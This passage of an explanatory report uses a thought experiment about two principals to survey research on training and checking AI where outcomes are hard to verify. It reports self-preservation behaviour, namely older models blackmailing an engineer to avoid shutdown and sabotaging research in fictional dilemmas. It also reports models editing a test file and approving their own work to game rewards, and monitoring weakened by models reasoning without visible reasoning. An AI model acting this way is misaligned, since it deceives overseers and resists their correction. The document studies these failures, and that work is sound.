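Systems with more tools are harder to check, because an evaluator has to test whether the system uses each tool properly and combines each pair properly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and 100 tools create 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. An evaluation team that can do five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang argue that one overall score would not solve this, because the system could still vary everything the score doesn't reflect. That would be a much bigger problem for Ben than for Ada, who cares about the final count.

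Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that above some level of capability a score-driven system does better by putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. If they are right, Ada's crystal count would be no safer than any other score.

### What a faithful agent still has to learn

The multitask model includes faithful agents as a special case. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the agent and the principal share the same objective, a bonus of zero gives the best possible outcome. Ben would not need to measure anything, because his agent would attend to care as well as clinics without a bonus.

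But that agent also knows what its efforts achieve for the principal, and a faithful AI system may not. In the equations for λ, a perfectly faithful system puts exactly the right weight *w* on everything. Ben has no list of these weights to give his system, so it has to learn them from evidence.

A standard formula from statistics shows why this may be slow. Suppose that each system needs to estimate one number. Ada's system has to learn how large a crystal must be to count, and Ben's has to learn how much freedom he would give up for a closer community. Each system starts with an uncertainty (variance) of *v* and sees *n* examples, each with random error of variance *e*. The uncertainty that remains is

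1 / (1/v + n/e)

Let *v* and *e* both equal 1. Ada can judge 99 crystals in an afternoon, which reduces her system's uncertainty to 0.01. If Ben can judge only one completed reform in thirty years, his system's uncertainty is still 0.5. Both systems are trying equally hard, but the expected squared error is 50 times as large for Ben's.

This is a problem of yield, since both systems learn to gather resources from the same bank statements, lawsuits and failed deals. Ben could speed up the learning by answering questions about imagined towns, if his answers accurately predict how he would feel about real ones.

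### When checking costs more than doing

The same contrast between quick and slow feedback drives a model of the whole economy by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In its simpler form, the model numbers all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and gives each task *i* two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

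cost to verify = w × t / S

*K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI systems can use. *S* is the experience of the human experts who check the work, *w* is their wage, and *t* is the time before the result is known. Firms automate a task when the cost of automating it is below the wage. They can afford to check the work when the cost of checking is below a budget, *B*.

With a wage of 1, a budget of 2 and experience of 10, an expert can afford to check any task whose result appears within 20 days. Weighing Ada's crystals takes a day and costs 0.1. Ben's school reform takes thirty years, or about 10,950 days, to show its result, so checking it costs 1,095, nearly 550 times the budget. The cost covers the entire wait because somebody remains responsible for the result until it is known.

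The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 tasks, before and after a large increase in computing power:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30 | 55 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 10 | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30 | 5 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30 | 5 |

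Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share they can afford to verify. In the example, the gap rises from −20% (40% − 60%) to 30% (90% − 60%). They point out that a negative gap can be misleading. Even at −20%, AI is doing ten tasks that nobody can afford to check. The unchecked share of AI's work rises from 25% to 39%.

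In the model, the first share provably approaches 100% as computing power grows, while the second depends on human experience. Experience may shrink, because people acquire it by doing the junior work that AI takes over. If experience fell from 10 to 5, experts could afford to check only results that appear within 10 days. Using AI to check AI looks cheaper, but systems built in similar ways may share blind spots. The model's remedies include training experts in simulations and building tools that reveal problems sooner.

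Firms still have a reason to use AI where they can't check it, since they keep the gains and pass on much of the risk. The model calls the resulting waste a leak:

leak = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here *L* is the amount of AI work, *s* is the part of it that people can verify, and τ measures how well AI is aligned with human intent. If τ is 1, the leak is zero no matter how little people check, so on this point the model is consistent with the hopeful view.

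Its equation for output is less encouraging because it counts only verified AI work. A perfectly faithful system that advised Ben on schools would do no damage but would add nothing to measured capacity. This is surely too pessimistic, because advice from an able and honest system has some value before anyone can confirm it, just as a good doctor's advice does.

The model also treats alignment as something that decays without maintenance. Let *T* be the share of human time spent on oversight, Δ the measurability gap when it is positive, and η the sensitivity of alignment to that gap. Setting the model's equation for change to zero gives the level at which alignment settles:

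τ = T / (T + ηΔ)

With *T* at 0.2, η at 1 and the gap at 0.3, alignment settles at 0.4. These values are only illustrative, and the model assumes the drift rather than deriving it from how AI systems learn. It also uses one τ for the whole economy, so it cannot show Ben's system drifting while Ada's stays aligned. If each principal had a separate gap, Ben's system would drift further, and the main premise of the hopeful view would fail for people whose values are hard to specify.

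Even without any drift, changing prices could make Ben's yield fall behind Ada's while he keeps half of all the money. Catalini and colleagues expect the price of measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, while trusted verification stays scarce. A dollar would then buy Ada more crystals every year, but Ben would have to spend more of each dollar on experts who can tell whether a school is any good.

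### Whether competition can supply what no single system offers

So far Ben has had to rely on one system, or on systems that share its faults. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user can do well by choosing among several AI systems when none is aligned with the user. In its example, a doctor wants the best treatment for each patient, and each drug company offers an AI adviser biased towards its own drugs. No adviser is trustworthy alone, but their biases favour different drugs and cancel out when averaged.

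The formal condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' utilities comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, from taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be that of system *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

| Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

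The number ε measures how far the user's values lie from the nearest mix. In the most general version of the result, each provider commits to how its system will behave, and the user tries them all and picks the one that helps most. The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider can do better by changing only its own system. In every such equilibrium the user can expect at least

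U\* − 2ε

where *U*\* is what a perfectly aligned system would provide. The same bound holds for a user who consults all the systems, provided that a perfectly aligned one could teach the user which action is best.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ben is getting less than the bound. Any provider could then win Ben's business by offering what a perfectly aligned system would offer. In equilibrium no provider wants to do that, so each provider's utility must be at least as high in the present outcome as in the one where Ben is served perfectly. The same must be true of the weighted average of the providers' utilities. That average is within ε of Ben's utility, up to a constant, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for Ben, which contradicts the assumption.

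Ben's values need to lie near some mix, but he does not need to know the weights, or even that they exist. If *U*\* is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, he is guaranteed at least 0.8. If ε is 0.45, the guarantee falls to zero, though he might still do well because the theorem only sets a minimum. In small simulated markets with up to six providers, Collina and colleagues found that users usually did better than the minimum but sometimes got exactly that. Adding a second provider generally helped a great deal.

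Values can lie outside every mix if all the providers err in the same direction. Suppose each system gives too much weight to clinics opened and none to whether patients feel respected. Then every positively weighted mix of the systems also gives respect no weight, and competition will not produce a system that does otherwise. The drug companies' biases cancel because each company wants to sell something different. But a bias towards what trainers can measure would come from the providers' shared training methods, so there is little reason to expect it to cancel.

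Collina and colleagues also consider providers who all aim at the user's values but make random errors. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough set of systems will satisfy the condition. With 10 actions and 10 states, about 415 systems are enough under their formula to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 1,660 are enough to get within 0.05. Fewer may be enough if the weights are chosen well.

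Their experiments suggest that real errors do not simply average out. They asked language models to predict how much people liked various movies, using 100 differently worded prompts to imitate 100 imperfect systems. The best weighted mix had about 75% less error than the best single system, which supports the idea that a mix can match people much more closely than any of its parts. But a simple average did worse than the best single system. In a similar test on 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best mix reduced the error by about 52%, though a language model also stood in for the human in that test.

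The theorem of Collina and colleagues also assumes that users judge correctly what each system is worth to them, which is a harder condition for Ben to meet. A provider can win him over with better service only if he recognizes it as better. Ben can compare two systems by how much money they make for him. If he compares their advice on schools, he may choose the one that sounds wiser, and providers will then compete to sound wise. Competition should therefore protect his share of resources better than his yield, as long as he can see the resources he actually controls.

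### Gaps that compound

How much an unequal system costs Ben depends on the stage at which it is unequal. Suppose that he and Ada start with the same wealth, and that hers grows by 10% a year and his by 9%. After 50 years she has multiplied hers by 117.4 and he has multiplied his by 74.4, so her share is

1.10⁵⁰ / (1.10⁵⁰ + 1.09⁵⁰) ≈ 61%

The gap keeps widening for as long as the difference in growth lasts:

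| Years | Ada's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 48% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 100 | 71% | 29% |
| 200 | 86% | 14% |

Now suppose that both grow by 10%, but Ben's system wastes a fifth of whatever he spends on flourishing. He loses 20% of what he could have achieved, whether he spends after 10 years or after 200. The one-point difference in growth causes a larger loss than this after about 24 years.

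A large gap in spending can still matter more than a gap in growth for a long time. If Ada's yield is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4, as in the first example of share and yield, a one-point difference in growth takes about 89 years to set him back as much. But Ben can reduce a spending gap by waiting for a system that understands him better, whereas waiting makes his position worse if his wealth is growing more slowly than Ada's.

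## Experiments on training AI with and without reliable checks

Ben gains from waiting for a system that understands him better only if developers learn to train AI well on work that is hard to check. Several experiments published in 2026 give evidence on whether they can. Most compare versions of the same model trained with better or worse checks.

### How training with a verifiable reward works

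Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. With a verifiable reward, a program scores each answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing the answer with a known correct one. In the simplest version, an answer gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program scores them all. The software then compares each score with the group's average:

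advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The software adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

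Nobody has to read the answers, so developers can repeat this process on an enormous number of problems. Where no program can check the answers, they need a substitute. People can rate the answers, or a second model can learn to predict those ratings. A language model can also judge the answers, either overall or against a checklist. All these substitutes make mistakes, and training will favor answers that benefit from them.

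Developers could also do without an outside score. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tried this on mathematics by rewarding a model for answers to which it already gave a high probability. They used the same training method with a reward for correct answers as a comparison. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on a standard set of math problems:

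| Reward | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| The model's own probability | 63.5% | 19.6% |

The collapse came largely from a bias towards short answers. Each additional word can only lower the probability of the whole answer, so the model could raise its reward by writing less. With the answer length fixed, the final score was 60.0%. At its best, the model trained without an outside score came within about three points of the model trained with one, which is encouraging for Ben. But he would have to know when to stop the training, and on a task without a check he would have no test results to judge that by.

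### Adding examples of human work

Many tasks have one part that a program can check and another that it can't. A programmer who asks for a bug fix wants the code to pass its tests, but also wants to recognize the program afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, developed a training method for such tasks, called VARL. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the first model's work from examples of good work, usually by people. The reward combines both signals:

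reward = (1 if the work passes the check, 0 if not) × D

Here *D* is the discriminator's estimated probability that the work came from the examples. A fix that passes its tests and looks human might get 0.6, while one that passes but replaces the whole program might get 0.05. A fix that fails its tests gets 0, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick that fools it at first tends to stop working once the model uses it often.

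Damani and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

| Task and measure | Before | With VARL | With the check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing: fixes that pass all tests | 50% | 65% | Similar, but with far larger changes to the code |
| Stories: preferred to a human's story | 2% | 22% | Slightly higher, but less varied |
| Arithmetic with a flawed check: problems really solved | 20% | 60% | Training led to cheating |

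In the bug-fixing task, the model trained on tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A model trained only to imitate human fixes made small edits but barely improved at fixing bugs. VARL matched the first model's accuracy and made small edits like the second, so on this measure it nearly closed the gap between the checkable and the uncheckable quality.

The gap closed only partly for stories. The model won 22% of comparisons with human-written stories, and it would have won half if it wrote as well as people. The check was only another language model's preference, and training on that preference alone gave more than half of the model's stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

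In the arithmetic task, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the file that tested its answer. When trained on the test result alone, it learned to edit the file instead of doing the arithmetic. The cheating rate stayed above 96% even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, at every strength the researchers tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, even though a tenth of the examples, which came from another AI model, contained the same kind of cheating.

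VARL trains two models against each other, which is unstable, and the researchers reduced but did not eliminate this problem. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, so the researchers gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. This meant that someone still had to decide which qualities mattered. The method used between 15,000 and 25,000 examples per task. Ben could perhaps collect that many letters from kind doctors, but not that many examples of flourishing societies. The discriminator rewards resemblance to existing work, so it would be of limited use to him if he wanted a school better than any that exists.

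### Turning a wish into a checklist

Ben might instead break a wish into smaller questions that a model can answer. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and another judges the answer against each item. The reward is the fraction of items that the answer satisfies. Suppose someone wants three bullet points about Paris that never use the word "travel". An answer with the right topic and number of points earns only 2/3 if it uses that word.

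The researchers trained Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, on about 56,000 requests whose requirements a program could check exactly. When they trained it with checklists, they used the exact checks only to measure the results. With a large outside judge, this training raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training on the exact checks instead raised it to 88.9%, so the checklists achieved about three quarters of that gain.

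A shorter set of training runs shows where the rest was lost:

| Checklist | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 73.9% |
| Written by an AI model | Large AI model | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | Large AI model | 86.6% |
| The true requirements | Exact program | 87.2% |

Better checklists would have added 2.6 points, and a perfect judge only another 0.6. Most of the remaining loss came from failing to write down what the request required, even though every requirement was in the request. Ben's requests leave much more unsaid, so he would probably lose more at this step.

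Partial credit is another danger for Ben. An answer that meets seven of eight requirements gets 0.875, even if the eighth is essential. A missing bullet point may be harmless, but if Ben's list for a good society had a hundred items, a system could satisfy all of them except citizens' freedom to leave and still get 0.99.

The method also depends on a good judge. When the researchers used a fixed copy of the original model as the judge, training brought no improvement. They then let the model judge its own work while it was learning, which would remove the need for a separate judge. It learned to approve nearly everything, and its real score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while its measured reward rose. With safeguards, the self-judging version reached 77.0%, a gain of about three points. One safeguard was a set of judgments already known to be correct, which is not available for the hardest goals.

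### Helping the judge

A checklist can also help a judge by giving it easier questions. Averaging the answers reduces random error as well. A single yes-or-no judgment has a variance of at most 1/4, and the average of *K* independent judgments has a variance of at most

1 / (4K)

With eight items, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. The benefit is smaller in practice because a judge that misunderstands one item may misunderstand others for the same reason.

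Dash and colleagues compared two AI judges with the exact program. The judges first assessed whole answers and then single requirements:

| Judge | Question | Correct work approved | Incorrect work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Whole answer | 48% | 66% |
| Smaller | One requirement | 87% | 72% |
| Larger | Whole answer | 55% | 71% |
| Larger | One requirement | 86% | 71% |

Part of this seemingly enormous improvement arises because a single requirement is easier to judge than a whole answer. The effect on training is a fairer comparison. Checklists raised the trained model's final score from 80.8% to 84.2% with the smaller judge, but lowered it slightly with the larger one, from 85.6% to 85.0%. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable. For example, when asked whether an answer listed two science fiction books, a judge might reject George Orwell's *1984*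 as political fiction, while the program only counted the items in the list.

Help from AI can also mislead people. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and others, explanations written by language models helped people check claims more efficiently but misled them when the explanations were wrong (cited in Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*).

Pang and colleagues tried to make the AI system's own mistakes easier to catch. They trained models that answer questions about pictures. A false claim that a cloudy sky is clear is easy to spot, but a false claim that a boat is made of wood may not be. Sixty-five volunteers had judged such claims, so the researchers knew how hard each was to check. They gave claim *i* the weight

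wᵢ = 1 − aᵢ

where *aᵢ* is the fraction of people who judged it correctly. If four of five people were right, the weight is 0.2, and if only one was, it is 0.8. During training, a wrong answer to a question with a high weight cost the model more.

Ten people who did not know which version had produced which sentence then looked for false statements in picture descriptions:

| Version of the model | Questions answered correctly | False statements people caught |
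|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained with the extra penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% |

Training for accuracy alone made the remaining errors harder to detect, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about inaccessible information, but it also made errors rarer. Multiplying the error rate by the fraction of errors that people missed gives about 12% undetected errors before training, 9% after training for accuracy and 5% with the extra penalty. These estimates are rough because the two columns come from different tasks. They suggest that a principal may still be better off with a more accurate system whose mistakes are harder to find, at least if the system is not trying to hide them.

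All of these tests used questions with known answers. Pang and colleagues had to know which claims were false before they could penalize the errors that people tend to miss. If everyone in Ben's town misjudges a reform in the same way, nobody there can identify the error to penalize it.

### Judgment on open-ended work

Research requires more judgment than tasks such as arithmetic and describing pictures, because a researcher has to decide what to try before anyone knows what will work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent carried out the work for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

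Sherburn defines skill at choosing experiments by the computing power needed to reach a given score, so a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the computing power has twice the skill. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as skilled as this baseline, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing power to match it. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The estimate of skill is imprecise because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

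AI can therefore do some open-ended tasks. Ada and Ben could both use this skill to develop a product or a cheaper source of energy, which supports the claim that they can keep equal shares of influence. But Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score to improve, while Ben also has to decide which problems are worth solving.

The evidence on that kind of judgment is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. No experiment had settled the question, so the researchers scored each model by how often it agreed with human experts. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. At first, the experts agreed with one another barely more often than chance. Their agreement improved after they discussed the proposals and the researchers dropped the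 judgments the experts were less sure about.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar contrast in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Past decisions can sometimes replace a check. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort proposals for management research into four levels of quality. The models were right about 31% of the time, a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better. Ben could similarly train a system on the past decisions of town councils he admires. The system would learn what those councils approved of, including projects that later turned out badly.

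Such training may also fail to carry over from one kind of judgment to another. In the online discussion under *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators wrote that it was unclear how much improving on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would help on others, and thought models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

These studies used different models and different standards for human performance, so the gap between 2.3 times the best expert and 60% agreement does not measure the effect of having a score. Still, models did best when someone had already chosen the problem.

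### Whether training on values carries over

Developers cannot train a system on every situation it will meet, so good behavior has to carry over from the situations in the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older models from Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, these models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The researchers gave it different kinds of additional training, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

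| Additional training | Amount | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because in that training data a user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice, whereas in the test the model had to act. Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and it gave the best overall result on a broader audit of the model's behavior. The wording of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude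 should behave and why, misbehavior was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

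The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score much more than it improved results in broader audits. Their success shows that some training methods carry over to new situations much better than others, but it doesn't show that value training generally carries over well. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about larger ones. They also don't fully understand why the successful methods worked, so developers can't yet predict when those methods will fail.

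If the result holds more widely, Ben should explain to his system why he wants clinics to open in the evening, not just list the opening hours. The system might then make sensible decisions about things he never mentioned, such as schools or buses. But the experiment tested easier cases, blackmail and sabotage, which are plainly wrong and fairly easy to recognize in a transcript. A system could avoid both and still have a poor sense of what makes a town friendly.

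Checking a system's motives may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read a system's written reasoning to judge whether it is sincere or just seeking approval will then have less evidence.

### Scores that stand in for goals

To report a result, the researchers had to measure the qualities that they described as hard to measure. They did this with substitutes:

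| What people care about | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| A fix that the programmer can recognize | How much of the code changed |
| A good story | Another model's preference, and the variety of styles |
| Following a request | Whether the answer passed fixed rules |
| Good judgment about research | Agreement with experts or journals |
| Good character | Misbehavior in fictional dilemmas and audits |

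Some of these substitutes are quite good. A small edit is usually easier to recognize than a complete rewrite. Agreement with experts is a weaker substitute, because a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a way to separate tasks that lack information from tasks with no settled answer. Let *X* be the request and *Y* the right response to it. The highest reliability that any model can reach is

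R\* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right response before anyone sees the request, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of it that the request removes. Suppose that 10 bits of information would settle what Ben wants from a school. His request supplies 4 bits, so the limit is 40%. Another 4 bits concern things that he knows but has not mentioned, and good questions could raise the limit to 80%. The last 2 bits concern matters that he has not decided, and no model can supply them.

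Majumdar treats this last part as permanent, but Ben may make up his mind during his thirty years of waiting. Until he does, an experimenter has no correct answer to compare with the system's guess. As evidence for the limits, Majumdar notes that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have leveled off well below the maximum, while the best scores on math benchmarks that have leveled off are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but later models could still score higher on writing.

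The most informative experiments have a reliable check but keep it out of training. Dash and colleagues left the exact rules out of training and then used them to grade the model. Damani and colleagues let their model tamper with one copy of a test and graded it with another. This let both teams see whether training on an imperfect signal had produced what they wanted. Ben's thirty-year reform has no such check, so applying these results to it means assuming that methods that work without access to a check also work when no check exists.

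Researchers could make that assumption more reasonable by using old decisions whose long-term outcomes are known. For example, they could train a system on the first-year results of past school reforms and grade its advice on the results after twenty years. The system would learn from evidence similar to what Ben has today, but the researchers could check its advice against known outcomes. They would still have to choose which results to count, such as graduation rates or earnings, and Ben might care more about whether the pupils had learned to think for themselves.

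## Experiments on recovering what people want

An AI system could learn which results of a school reform Ben cares about by guessing or by asking him. Researchers usually test both skills by removing part of a complete request and checking whether a system recovers it. They can score the outcome because they know what they removed. This is a good test for wishes Ben hasn't mentioned, but a weaker one for wishes he can't put into words, and it can't cover questions he hasn't decided.

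### Guessing what the user left out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that people might have for three kinds of work: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, should mention visas to somebody who is going abroad. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other 10. They said that a model had guessed a requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it. These are the averages for three models:

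| Unstated requirements | Guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Requirements about format | 70.7% |
| Requirements that apply only in some situations | 22.9% |

Many of Ben's wishes are of the last kind. He wants a clinic to open in the evening if its patients work during the day, and a school to be strict with some children but not with others. Ada's wish for crystals has few such conditions.

Stronger models guessed more of the unstated requirements. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed 44.7%, compared with about 37% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones probably do better. But the guesses could change when a model was updated. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, the new version was 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. Across several such updates, large drops in how often a model met a requirement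 were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Users could not solve this by stating every requirement, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the researchers added more of them to the prompt.

Models often guess correctly by assuming what most people would mean. In an example from *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025), a user asks how the stock is doing today without naming a company, and the model looks up the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index. GPT-4o solved 33% of the requests with missing details this way. This works for Ben as long as he wants what most people want, but it will miss whatever is unusual about his idea of a good society.

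Ben may not be able to tell that his system is guessing. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote the same short program ten times from an incomplete description. On average, these programs differed from one another more than programs written from complete descriptions did. But on 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks from a standard set of Python problems, depending on the model and the version of the set, all ten programs behaved identically. Some of these shared guesses may have been right, but comparing the programs would not have shown a user that the description was incomplete.

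People also tend to explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models tended to fill in missing details and attempt a full answer before the user had finished. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier replies from the conversation recovered part of the loss, because the model could no longer rely on details it had invented.

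This weakness hurts Ben more than Ada, who can say nearly everything in her first message. It is also fairly shallow, because if deleting old replies helps, some of the loss comes from how models handle a conversation rather than from how complicated the user's wishes are.

### Asking before acting

A system that can't guess a missing detail can ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real reports of software faults. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing many of the details a programmer would need. Coding agents, AI systems that edit and run programs by themselves, then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user. The agents rarely asked questions unless ordered to, so the researchers had to order them to ask.

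Asking questions raised the number of faults fixed by up to 74% compared with working from the short report alone. In this small group of models, Claude Sonnet 4 lost the least from a poor description, reaching 89% of its success rate with full reports. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.5, reached up to 80%, and two older open models reached 59% and 54%.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, let agents decide for themselves whether to ask. They removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts:

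| Model and kind of task | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, using online tools | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, using online tools | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, office work | 62% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2, repairing code | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, repairing code | 96% | 79% | 79% |

The two scores are 100% because the researchers chose tasks that these models could complete. GPT-5.2 recovered its whole loss on code repair and asked questions in 81% of its attempts. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing. In most other cases, asking questions recovered part of the loss.

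Pu and colleagues also compared kinds of missing information. Across the five models they tested, they found no consistent difference between how hard it was to recover a missing goal and a missing file name or spending limit. Vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When the researchers deleted a detail altogether, agents could sometimes tell that something was missing, but they often made confident and wrong assumptions about phrases like "an appropriate color", which is vague in the same way as "a flourishing society".

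Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the test much harder. Each of their 300 tasks leaves out three to five details that an agent can't guess, and the agent discovers most of these gaps only after it starts work. For example, it might have to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told what "quick" means. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks. When it had to notice the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39% and 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% on the database tasks and from 67% to 1% on the programming tasks.

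These scores are so low partly because one unfilled gap fails the whole task. Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its chance of filling each gap were independent of the others, it would fill all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time in a single attempt:

0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14

By the same arithmetic, a system is much less likely to fill every gap in a complicated wish. If Ben's wish had 40 gaps, a system with a 95% chance of filling each one would fill them all only 13% of the time. But Ben's wish can tolerate more errors than a database query can. A town with 38 of the 40 things he wanted would probably still please him, unless one of the missing two was essential.

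Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for filling gaps and a penalty for useless questions. The model got better at asking questions and at completing the tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other. That is good news for Ben, although the trainers could calculate the reward only because they had a list of the gaps.

Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often leveled off or fell as agents asked more. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was a busy executive or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help. It asked 124 questions when told the user was busy and 266 when told the user was waiting, and it recovered less of its lost performance when it asked fewer. This burden falls mostly on Ben, who has more to explain than Ada.

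In all of these experiments on asking, the "user" was another AI model that already had the missing facts. It did not get tired or have to work out its preferences. The results are therefore encouraging for wishes that Ben could state if asked, but a real person may be unable to answer even a very good question.

### Interviewing people about their tastes

Interviews can reveal some preferences that people find hard to list. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally discover a user's hidden preferences through conversation, though how well they did depended heavily on the task. This study also used simulated users.

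In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person's Claude agent then went to an online trading floor and tried to get them a book they would enjoy. The participants and their agents also ranked the same ten books. They agreed on which of two books ranked higher in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

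Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a modest result for a wish as simple as a good summer read. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. In the terms used for Ada and Ben, the agents were good at trading, which protects a principal's share, but weaker at knowing what the principal wants, which determines the yield.

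### Agents that buy and sell for people

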